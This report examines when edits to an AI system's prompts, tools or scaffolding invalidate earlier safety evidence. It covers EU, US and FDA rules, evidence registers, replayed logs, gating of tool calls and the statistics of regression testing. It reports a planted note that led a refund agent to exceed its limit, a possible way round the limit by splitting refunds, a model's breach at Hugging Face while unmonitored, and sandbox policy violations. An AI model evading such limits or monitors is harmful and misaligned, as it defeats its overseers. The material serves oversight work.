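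Anthropic's regular reports should eventually cover all four changes if its staff test current configurations for each report, but the delay could be considerable. Claude Code has nearly one stable release a day, so about 165 releases could fall between reports six months apart. Paixão and colleagues found that 29% of releases across five agents changed the instructions or tool definitions. At that rate, nearly 50 of the 165 releases would include such changes.

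Under Google DeepMind's capability levels, each of the four changes would matter if it took the model past a tracked or critical level. The company would have to run a test to find out whether it had.

### The case for and against "significant"

A looser word like "significant" has advantages. A rule that counted the changed words in a prompt would send a harmless rewrite to reviewers but miss the removal of the instruction "ask before deleting files". The compute triggers were precise enough for an auditor to check, but they missed every improvement in scaffolding. A company that reviews "significant" changes can also respond to a kind of change it did not foresee when it wrote the policy.

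Staff often can't tell whether a change is significant until they have tested it. The clearest case is OpenAI's example of updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. If nobody expects a gain and no rule requires a test, the gain may go unnoticed. Anthropic's bug with idle sessions began as a change to save money, and several rounds of review revealed no sign of its effect.

The Hugging Face breach is a more serious example of the same problem. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke in because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that depends on an estimate of capability will be missing when the estimate is too low. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at or above the level of its Sol model, which requires about 20% extra computation. It also monitors all of Astra's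 work with tools, and staff can check whether Astra is using tools without estimating its capability.

Vague terms are also hard for outsiders to enforce. Two people could disagree about whether adding a terminal makes a report "no longer reasonably applicable", and neither would be clearly wrong. The company that decides is also the one a delay would hurt. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified", and criticizes it for generally not stating how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

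OpenAI could keep the flexible wording and add a trigger based on test scores. Its automated evaluations already have preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. If OpenAI ran these evaluations on every release that changed the prompt, tools or budget, a rise in the score could trigger a full review, and no one would have to judge the size of the edit. The tests would need enough tasks to detect small gains.

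## Which changes trigger new duties in law?

In the European Union, giving a model new tools or instructions can create legal duties even when its weights stay the same. Who bears those duties depends mainly on what the product is for and who made the change. California's law applies to "substantially modified" models but doesn't define the term. The US government has not published the details of its arrangement.

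### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are working products such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants, and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text, and was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must then also evaluate the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

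These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A coding agent usually meets neither condition, so the rules on changes to high-risk systems would not have covered the prompt edit that made Claude Code worse.

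The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the trade association Leaseurope (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

### When a change to a high-risk system is substantial

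Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. A later change is a **substantial modification** if it was not foreseen or planned in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the definition is still in the Act after the July 2026 amendments.

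A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that under the EU's general guidance on product rules, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

The definition is not limited to changes in the weights. CERRE proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may affect compliance. Its list includes new tools and data sources, agent scaffolding, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, as well as changes to safety filters and human oversight. This is only a recommendation, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

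In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed. The case is harder to classify if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, because the code and training data stay the same but the system may reject different people.

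The Act's exemption for foreseen changes works much like the engineering standards' treatment of settings that the original assessment covered. The exemption also applies to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. A provider can therefore avoid some later reassessments by making the initial assessment broader, though this would be harder for a free-form system prompt than for a fixed template.

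Small updates can also add up to a large change. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks for this, but says routine updates should generally stay outside the rules. Companies that frequently update AI products would benefit from that advice, and Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input.

Trying a change on a few users first, as Anthropic promised to do with some changes to Claude Code, may not avoid the rules either. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Testing an updated high-risk system on real users could count as deploying the modified system, unless the test follows the Act's procedure for such trials.

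Any company that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, even if it was previously only a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or changes another system's intended purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk.

A change of purpose matters most for general-purpose assistants, which usually have no conformity assessment and so no approved baseline for judging a change. CERRE is confident that a company becomes a provider if it builds a tool on a general-purpose chatbot to filter job applications. It is less sure about a company whose HR staff use the ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs. Agents are an even harder case, because they may start doing high-risk work as part of a broader task without anyone having chosen that purpose.

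### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Companies also modify other developers' models, usually by fine-tuning them. The Commission considers such a company to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test compares the computation used for the modification with that used for the original training:

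C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to become a provider. A fine-tuning run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be less than 2% of the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the circumstances in which this happens to a modifier as exceptional.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. In the example above, the modifier's limit would be one-sixth as high if the developer kept its figure secret.

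Like the developers' own compute triggers, this test does not count new prompts, tools and scaffolds, because they use no training computation. It also does not count running the finished model for longer. The outside team that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13% to 95% would not have become the model's provider under this test.

The one-third figure is only an indicator and the Guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so someone could argue that a scaffold with such a large effect significantly changes the model's capabilities. The argument would probably fail, because the Guidelines treat a company that builds a model into a product as a possible provider of the system, not of the model.

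The Commission regards everything the original developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that fine-tunes its own model therefore does not create a new one, but it must keep the documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also assess the risks continuously.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies a gap between these two positions. When an outside company's modification stays below the threshold, neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify who must ensure compliance. This could mean that nobody updates the model's documentation.

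### Tools and prompts in the Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers more changes outside the weights. Companies sign it voluntarily to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, not providers of AI systems, but it defines "model" broadly enough to include versions with different tools or safeguards.

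Before release, the provider must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It also includes the system prompt.

The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. OpenAI's event-based trigger follows this rule, but the Code gives more examples. Besides serious incidents and material changes in use, the Code lists near misses, developments suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, and material changes in the model's capabilities or tendencies that result from additional tools or more inference compute.

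The Code explicitly names inference compute, which settles a point that OpenAI's frameworks leave unclear. The example about inaccurate assessments could apply when a third party publishes a better scaffold that shows the original tests underestimated the model.

If the provider makes the change deliberately, it has to complete a full risk assessment and update the report before release. For other events, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both. A company that releases a new version nearly every day therefore has a strong incentive to decide that each change is immaterial. As a partial safeguard, the Code also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies. The trigger points can depend on elapsed time, training compute, inference compute, user access or affordances, which include the model's access to tools, computing power and physical systems.

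Providers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Giving a model a terminal would seem to change its affordances and so rule out the exception, but it might not under OpenAI's version of the exception, which mentions only capabilities.

Another exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The new model must then meet three conditions for each risk:

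- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference, including in affordances, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The third condition is important for tools because a model may get identical scores on written questions with and without a terminal, but the terminal is still a known difference. A model that meets all three conditions also doesn't need testing by independent evaluators. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

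The Code's main weakness is that its update rules bind the model's provider, while other companies make many of the changes. Providers must monitor how people use their models, but CERRE points out that a provider with many API customers may be unable to track every use.

### California, New York and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that term, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A developer could count new tools and scaffolds as substantial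 modifications, or only retraining.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it will probably leave developers a similar choice.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether adding tools to a model already on the market would count as a release.

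### A hospital connects an assistant to patient records

Suppose that in 2029, when all the EU's high-risk rules apply, a hospital uses a general-purpose chat assistant to draft letters. The assistant's developer also trained its underlying model, which has systemic risk. The hospital then connects the assistant to patient records and gives it a tool for ordering drugs and tests, but nobody retrains the model.

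The hospital does not become the provider of a new model, because it used no training compute. It may become the provider of a high-risk system, depending on what the new tools are for. If the assistant only fills in orders that a doctor dictates, it may still be an ordinary office tool. If it reads a patient's records and recommends a drug and dose, it is probably a medical device that needs independent assessment, and therefore high-risk. The hospital would then have changed the assistant's purpose and would take on a provider's duties. These duties would apply even if the hospital never sells the system, because the Act also covers systems an organisation puts into service for its own use.

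Requiring a doctor to approve each order would not avoid these duties. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

The developer's marketing could change the answer. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, under the same draft, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses. Banning them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show doctors using the assistant to choose treatments. In that case, the developer may already have been the provider of a high-risk system, and the question for the hospital would be whether its new tools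 were a substantial modification.

If the hospital has become the provider of the ordering system, the duties divide roughly as follows:

| Matter | Developer of the model and assistant | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Keeps its documentation up to date and continues to assess systemic risks | Has no duties as a model provider |
| The ordering system | Gives the hospital information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses | Ensures that the whole system, including its prompt and tools, passes a conformity assessment |
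| News of the change | Updates its Model Report if the change in use materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks | Appears to have no direct duty to tell the developer |
| Later changes | Assesses its own changes to the model | Needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification |

The hospital could have trouble meeting its duties if the developer had ruled out high-risk uses, because one provision of the Act would then release the developer from helping. Another provision requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what help they will give, and it has no such exception. CERRE finds it unclear how the two provisions interact, so before connecting the records, a hospital should settle by contract what help the developer will give.

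The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit for products covered by other safety laws that protect people at least as well. Medical devices could be included, which would reduce the hospital's work under the AI Act but not under device law.

One hospital's new tools would hardly affect the systemic risk of a widely used model. If the model's developer launched the same ordering tool for every hospital in Europe, it would be the provider of the ordering system and would also have to consider whether the tool had undermined its Model Report.

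A change to one AI system can also affect another that relies on its output. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patient data under a plan that the original assessment covered, so this is probably not a substantial modification. But the second system now receives risk scores unlike those in its validation tests, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. CERRE finds it unclear how the Act's definition applies to such a combination or which company should be responsible.

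### The case for and against compute thresholds

The Commission uses training compute mainly because companies can estimate it fairly easily. The figure reflects the size of the model and the amount of training data, and an estimate within 30% is accurate enough. A company planning to fine-tune a model can therefore work out in advance whether it will become a provider. A test of capabilities would cost more, and its result would depend on the scaffold. Because the threshold is high, small companies that adapt a model for their own customers also avoid duties designed for its original developer.

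A relative threshold is also fairer than a fixed one. Training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation, so a fixed limit would penalise companies for choosing larger models.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, and acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning with much less compute may be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would still miss every change made outside the weights.

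The Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible for systemic risk, partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how the changes will affect that risk. The same argument applies to scaffolds, because the developer may be just as unable to foresee what someone else's scaffold will do.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that other rules cover these changes. The Code requires developers to respond to new tools and uses, and the high-risk rules would require the hospital to assess its ordering system. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who counts as a model's provider, as long as other rules determine when to test again.

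Those other rules work less well when a company turns another developer's model into a powerful hacking agent. The company has used no training compute, and the agent needs no conformity assessment if its purpose is not on the high-risk list. The model's developer remains responsible for reassessing the risk but may not know that the agent exists.

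## How can one tell which evidence a change invalidates?

A change invalidates the evidence that depended on whatever changed. Engineers can't trace those dependencies through a language model as they can through a conventional design, but they can still record what each test result depends on, replay old runs under new rules, and compare versions statistically. These methods reduce retesting, though all of them can miss a change that matters.

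### The cost of repeating every test

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends testing an agent after any change to its prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. Retesting after every change is reasonable for quick checks but not for a full safety assessment. An agent with 12 optional tools has 2¹² = 4,096 possible tool sets. Detecting a three-point fall in a success rate can take about 1,770 trials per version, so testing every tool set that thoroughly would take more than 7 million runs, and the next edit to the system prompt could put all the results in doubt.

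An option that takes less work is a small, fixed set of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes building one from core workflows and earlier failures, and running it automatically after a change to the model version, prompt templates or retrieval ranking, or a major update to the documents. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals and similar faults, but allow harmless differences in wording. They are good at catching old faults that return, but less likely to catch new kinds.

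Developers can also choose tests to suit the change. *CASPER* (2026) automates this choice using slices, groups of related cases that a system should handle about equally well. A single failed case may be due to chance, and an average over all cases can hide a large loss in one slice.

### The Evidence Validity Register

Srivastava proposes keeping an Evidence Validity Register. Each entry links a claim to its test results and to the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory and controls. It also lists an owner, a review date and the events that would invalidate the evidence.

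The entry lists the components that the evidence depends on and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When someone changes a component, the team grades the change as a patch, a minor change or a major change. A default table then gives the result:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
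| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A larger change or a more important dependency moves the evidence one step along the scale, which runs from "no effect" to "invalid". "Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until the team reruns the test, but it can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved".

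Whoever authorised the system must review that decision if it relied on evidence now marked "retest" or "invalid". An entry that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a team can't avoid retesting by leaving the list empty. Srivastava describes the table as illustrative defaults that organisations may tighten.

### The refund agent

Srivastava demonstrates the register on an invented customer service agent that can read accounts and issue refunds up to a limit. In 3 of 20 tests, a note planted in a retrieved document caused the agent to request a refund above the limit. None of 25 forced over-limit requests went through, but 25 trials were too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 13.7%. The team had set a maximum of 10% in advance, so the claim that the server blocks such refunds remained unresolved.

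The team then adds a separate authorisation service on the server. An independent reviewer forces 60 over-limit requests, and the service blocks them all. This lowers the upper bound to 6%, low enough to support the claim for that configuration. Srivastava still allows only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer tickets, because there is no evidence from realistic use that the agent never completes an unauthorised refund.

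The register has four entries for this agent. The table shows how four possible changes would affect them.

| Change | Test of over-limit refunds | Monitoring drill | Test of access to customer data | Drill on detection speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the system prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change to the control on data access | No effect | No effect | Retest | No effect |
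| Minor model update | Retest | No effect | Review | No effect |
| Major model change | Invalid | Review | Retest | No effect |

The refund test lists the model as a critical dependency, so a major model change invalidates the test and the claim about the server becomes unresolved again. The test lists the prompt as only relevant, so a patch to the prompt has no effect.

These ratings are debatable. The reviewer forced the over-limit requests, so the result depends mainly on the authorisation service. A new model might hardly affect it, but it might also get around the limit by splitting a large refund into several small ones. The test with planted notes depends much more on the model and prompt, but none of the four entries covers it.

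Srivastava chose the ratings to reproduce a table in a companion specification. The example therefore shows that the rules give definite answers, but it can't show whether a real team would list the right dependencies.

### What the register can miss

The short instruction that made Claude Code worse would probably have counted as a patch. Under the default table, a patch would not have affected evidence that listed the prompt as relevant. If the evidence had listed the prompt as critical, the patch would have led only to a review, and the reviewer would have seen weeks of good test results.

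*The Troy Moment* (2026) gives another example, in which a short prompt edit changed how agents ended impossible tasks. Both versions of the prompt offered the same seven actions, including stopping and asking a human for help, but only one told the agents to stop if the tests they had to pass were logically flawed.

A team could grade edits by subject instead of length, and treat any edit about permissions, approval or refusals as at least a minor change. That would catch the removal of "ask before deleting files", but it might miss the addition of "avoid unnecessary questions", which could have the same effect.

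Lists of dependencies can also be incomplete, and the rule about empty lists does not catch an entry that names four components and omits a fifth. Srivastava's list of component types does not include reasoning effort or the inference budget, so one team might record a change to either under "model" and another might not record it at all. New components are harder to cover, because an entry written before a tool existed can't list it. If a team adds a file reader to an agent that can send email, someone should review the old email test, but the change will trigger that review only if the test's entry depends on the whole tool list.

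Small changes can also add up. A coding agent's instructions and tools might change about 50 times in six months. If each change counted as a patch, evidence that listed those parts as relevant would never need a review. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and recommends a limit on accumulated changes, but does not specify one. Teams could grade how much the current prompt differs from the one originally tested, not only from the previous version.

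Srivastava has not validated the method empirically, and the register exists only as a demonstration script. He proposes seven hypotheses for future testing, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost. None of them addresses how often evidence marked "no effect" has actually become unreliable. A company could measure this by rerunning a random sample of the tests it had decided to skip.

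### Replaying recorded runs

Logs can provide some of the missing evidence, but rerunning the agent rarely reproduces what happened. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives several reasons. A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, tools may read data that has since changed, and retries can alter the number of steps. To test a fix, developers need to change one component of the recorded run and keep everything else the same.

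Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out in *AGENT-RISK* what logs can establish about a proposed change. In their main example, a second model scores the risk of each tool call, and a gate allows or blocks the call based on that score. Suppose an agent makes four calls with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 while the gate allows everything. A new gate that blocks scores above 0.94 would allow the first two calls and block the third.

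What happens next depends on the gate. If it ends the run, the company can use the log up to that point and state what it assumes about the aftermath. If the gate refuses the call and lets the agent try again, the log contains no record of how the agent would respond. The total risk therefore has three parts:

P(harm) = P(harm in unchanged runs) + P(harm in stopped runs) + P(harm in runs that continue differently)

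The log settles the first part and, with the stated assumption, the second. For the third, Zhao and colleagues restore a copy of the agent's environment saved just before the block, then run the agent from there under the new gate.

The method assumes that nothing else changes, including the tools, the users and the software that runs the model. The agent must not know about the new gate in advance, and a restored environment must behave like the original. The company must also justify the assumption, used in these experiments, that a stopped run counts as a failed task but causes no further harm.

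### The 7,200-episode test

Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 runs of an agent in a command-line sandbox with no calls blocked. They used that log to predict how two gates that refuse risky calls but let the agent try again would affect harm, defined as the agent breaking a stated sandbox policy. They fixed their predictions before looking at the results of 14,400 live runs, 7,200 with each gate.

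| | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Logged runs in which the gate would block a call | 1,032 (14%) | 2,929 (41%) |
| Harm rates compatible with the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Prediction after rerunning those cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

For the stricter gate, the log contained 387 harmful runs that the gate would not have changed. Another 23 runs had already caused harm before being blocked at their last step, and the reruns produced 730 more harmful runs. The total is 1,140 harmful runs out of 7,200, or 15.8%.

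The decision rule required a harm rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%, allowing for sampling error. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, the rule approved the stricter gate and rejected the looser one, as it did with the live results. A simpler method that treated every refusal as the end of the run estimated the looser gate's harm rate at 24.5%. Taken at face value, that estimate would have led the company to approve a gate that failed the live test.

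The reruns took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates live on all the tasks, and half as many as a smaller live test that would usually have reached the same decisions. Both comparisons exclude the calls used to create the original log. If the company had to create the log first, the total would be about twice that of the smaller live test. The saved environments took up 441 GB.

What the company logs also matters. In a separate set of 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues put an upper bound of 6.4% on the rate of harm under a gate that ends runs, using a log that recorded harm at each step. When the log recorded only whether harm had occurred at some point, the bound rose to 15.9%, because they could not tell whether the gate would have ended the run before the harm.

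The approach is less useful for changes to models and prompts. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log could not establish whether any earlier result still held. A new prompt changes the model's input from the first step, so most runs would probably need repeating from the start.

They also found that the share of runs ending in an abort was 7 percentage points higher when the prompt told the agent about a gate than when the same gate was unannounced (95% interval 2 to 12). Under Srivastava's scheme, that announcement could easily count as a patch.

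The experiments used cooperative agents from one family of open-weight models. In all four comparisons with retry gates, live harm was slightly higher than predicted, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The checks on restored environments compared only files, but many products affect things that nobody can restore, such as a customer's inbox after an agent has sent an email.

### Safety cases that track changes

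A safety case has to connect these results to a conclusion and keep that connection current. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a case after deployment as a subject that still needed research.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) offers one procedure for autonomous systems. Engineers mark the parts of the argument that a change might reopen and estimate the cost of replacing the evidence for each. After a change, they rank the affected parts by cost and importance to safety, choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review, and record the new evidence under a new version number. This helps a team decide what to do first, but the team still has to mark the right parts in advance.

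*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* provides a safety case pattern for systems whose models, scaffolds and tools keep changing. The main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after an update. To support it, the developer shows that the update followed the change procedure, that safety scores did not fall significantly from the previous version, and that indicators from live use stay within preset limits. The developer updates this dynamic safety case along with the product.

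The test for a significant fall is likely to miss a real one when there are few trials. With 100 independent trials per version, it would miss a fall from 90% to 87% about nine times in ten. A better claim is that any fall is smaller than a stated margin. If both versions scored 90 out of 100, the 95% interval for the difference would still run from about −8 to +8 points, so the developer could not rule out a five-point loss. The same paper uses a margin of this kind in its pattern for comparing an AI system with existing practice.

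*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that Google DeepMind's public safety case on scheming did not make clear whether its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only the model or also its scaffold, memory and tools. The reviewers listed 11 components in their own description of the deployed system and concluded that the capability tests covered only the language model.

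Google DeepMind limited the case to immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable conditions for when it would stop applying. The reviewers recommend stating the model version, deployment context and capability thresholds within which a case holds, and the events that require a reassessment. They warn that a case without these details "degrades silently". The reviewers worked mainly from public documents, so Google DeepMind may have had more detailed internal records.

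The tools that produce the evidence can also change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence in a safety case, and recommends tracking generated evidence and the events that invalidate it. If a language model graded the original tests and its developer has since updated it, new scores may not be comparable with the old ones, even if the assessed agent is unchanged.

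### How many trials does a comparison need?

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in an agent's success rate from 90% to 87%. With a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of independent trials for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.90 and p₂ is 0.87, so n is about 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or 1,770. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required chance of detection. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many trials.

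Running both versions on the same tasks, called pairing, usually reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks affect both versions equally. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and unpaired evaluation on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15.

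The saving depends on how often the two versions give different results. If they disagree on a share d of tasks, and the difference in their success rates is δ, the required number of tasks is:

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

To detect a three-point fall, the developer needs about 860 tasks if the two versions' results differ on 10% of them, and about 430 if they differ on 5%. In the first case, the results would differ on about 86 tasks, with the new version typically failing 56 that the old one solved and solving 30 that the old one failed.

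*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the questions where one version succeeds and the other fails help to show which version is better. Its test measures how often the new version is the one that fails on these questions. If neither version is better, this should happen about half the time. With enough questions, the test could distinguish a drop of 0.3% from noise.

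Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half. They designed this approach for techniques that make models cheaper to run, such as compression. The approach is riskier for prompt edits, because a new instruction might make the model fail a question that no earlier change had affected.

Some common mistakes make a comparison look stronger than it is. A model often gets questions on the same subject right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. When Kotawala allowed for this on another leaderboard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate, up from four. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant difference also produces extra false alarms, unless the test uses a stricter threshold. Even with a sound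 one-sided 5% test, a company that made 165 harmless releases in six months should expect about eight false alarms.

*AgentAssay* (2026) reports cutting the cost of regression tests for agents by a factor of 5 to 20. Its method sets the number of trials according to how much the agent's behaviour varies, and does some checks on recorded runs at no extra cost. Those checks can't replace new runs after a prompt edit, because recordings of the old version don't show how the agent would respond to the new instruction.

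### Rare, severe harms

A clean test result can still be weak evidence. For the refund agent's 60 forced attempts with no failures, the two-sided 95% upper bound is:

1 − 0.025^(1/60) ≈ 0.06

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 17 attempts.

Forcing the dangerous step makes testing more efficient, provided that the forced attempts resemble real ones. The rate of harm also depends on how often the agent attempts the step unforced, and measuring that separately shows what to retest after a change. A prompt edit may make the agent attempt such refunds more often, but it shouldn't affect how the server handles them. The team would need to remeasure the rate of attempts but could probably keep the server result.

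In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and expands it if the results are good. This tests the product on tasks its developers may not have thought of, and limits how many people a fault can affect. But even a large pilot can miss a rare harm. If a change doubled a harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 sessions, a pilot of 1,000 sessions would have an 18% chance of including at least one case. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a comparison would need about 235,000 sessions per version. Attackers may also wait until the new version reaches everyone.

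Monitoring after release prevents harm only if someone can act in time. Srivastava calculates the share of failures contained by multiplying the probabilities that the monitor detects a failure, that staff respond in time, and that their response contains it. With values of 90%, 80% and 80%, monitoring would contain 58% of failures. That may be good enough for refunds, which a company can often recover. Monitoring is much less useful when an agent publishes private medical records, because people may copy them before anyone reads the alert.

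## Can changes be approved in advance, including those an agent makes itself?

Regulators already approve some changes in advance. Before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer describes the change, the tests it must pass and the risks it brings, and can later make the change without applying again. The EU's exemption for foreseen changes follows the same idea. Advance approval works well for changes that people plan, such as retraining a model on more data, but less well when an AI agent finds new tools or rewrites its own software, because nobody can describe those changes beforehand.

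### Plans that FDA approves with the device

In the United States, a company normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let FDA approve a **predetermined change control plan** together with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no further application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts. The current edition, reissued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts.

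One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor whose AI model sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, so it writes a plan:

- In the **description of modifications**, it lists the planned changes and the performance it expects. It also states how often it will update the model, whether software will install the updates automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
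- In the **modification protocol**, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the model, with pass marks fixed in advance. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies detected) must stay within a set margin.
- In the **impact assessment**, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.

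The manufacturer measures that margin against the original device. If each version only had to come within two points of the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity by ten points. Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss to about two points, however many updates there are. Small changes can still add up in quantities the manufacturer doesn't measure.

FDA interprets these plans strictly. In the same example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to claim this ability, because its plan included no method for testing predictions. In another example, a company makes the planned change to its ventilator software but has to apply again because it tested the change against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Most companies that want to alter the plan itself also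 have to apply again.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found them for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. There is therefore little experience to show how well they work.

### An insulin app with an approved plan

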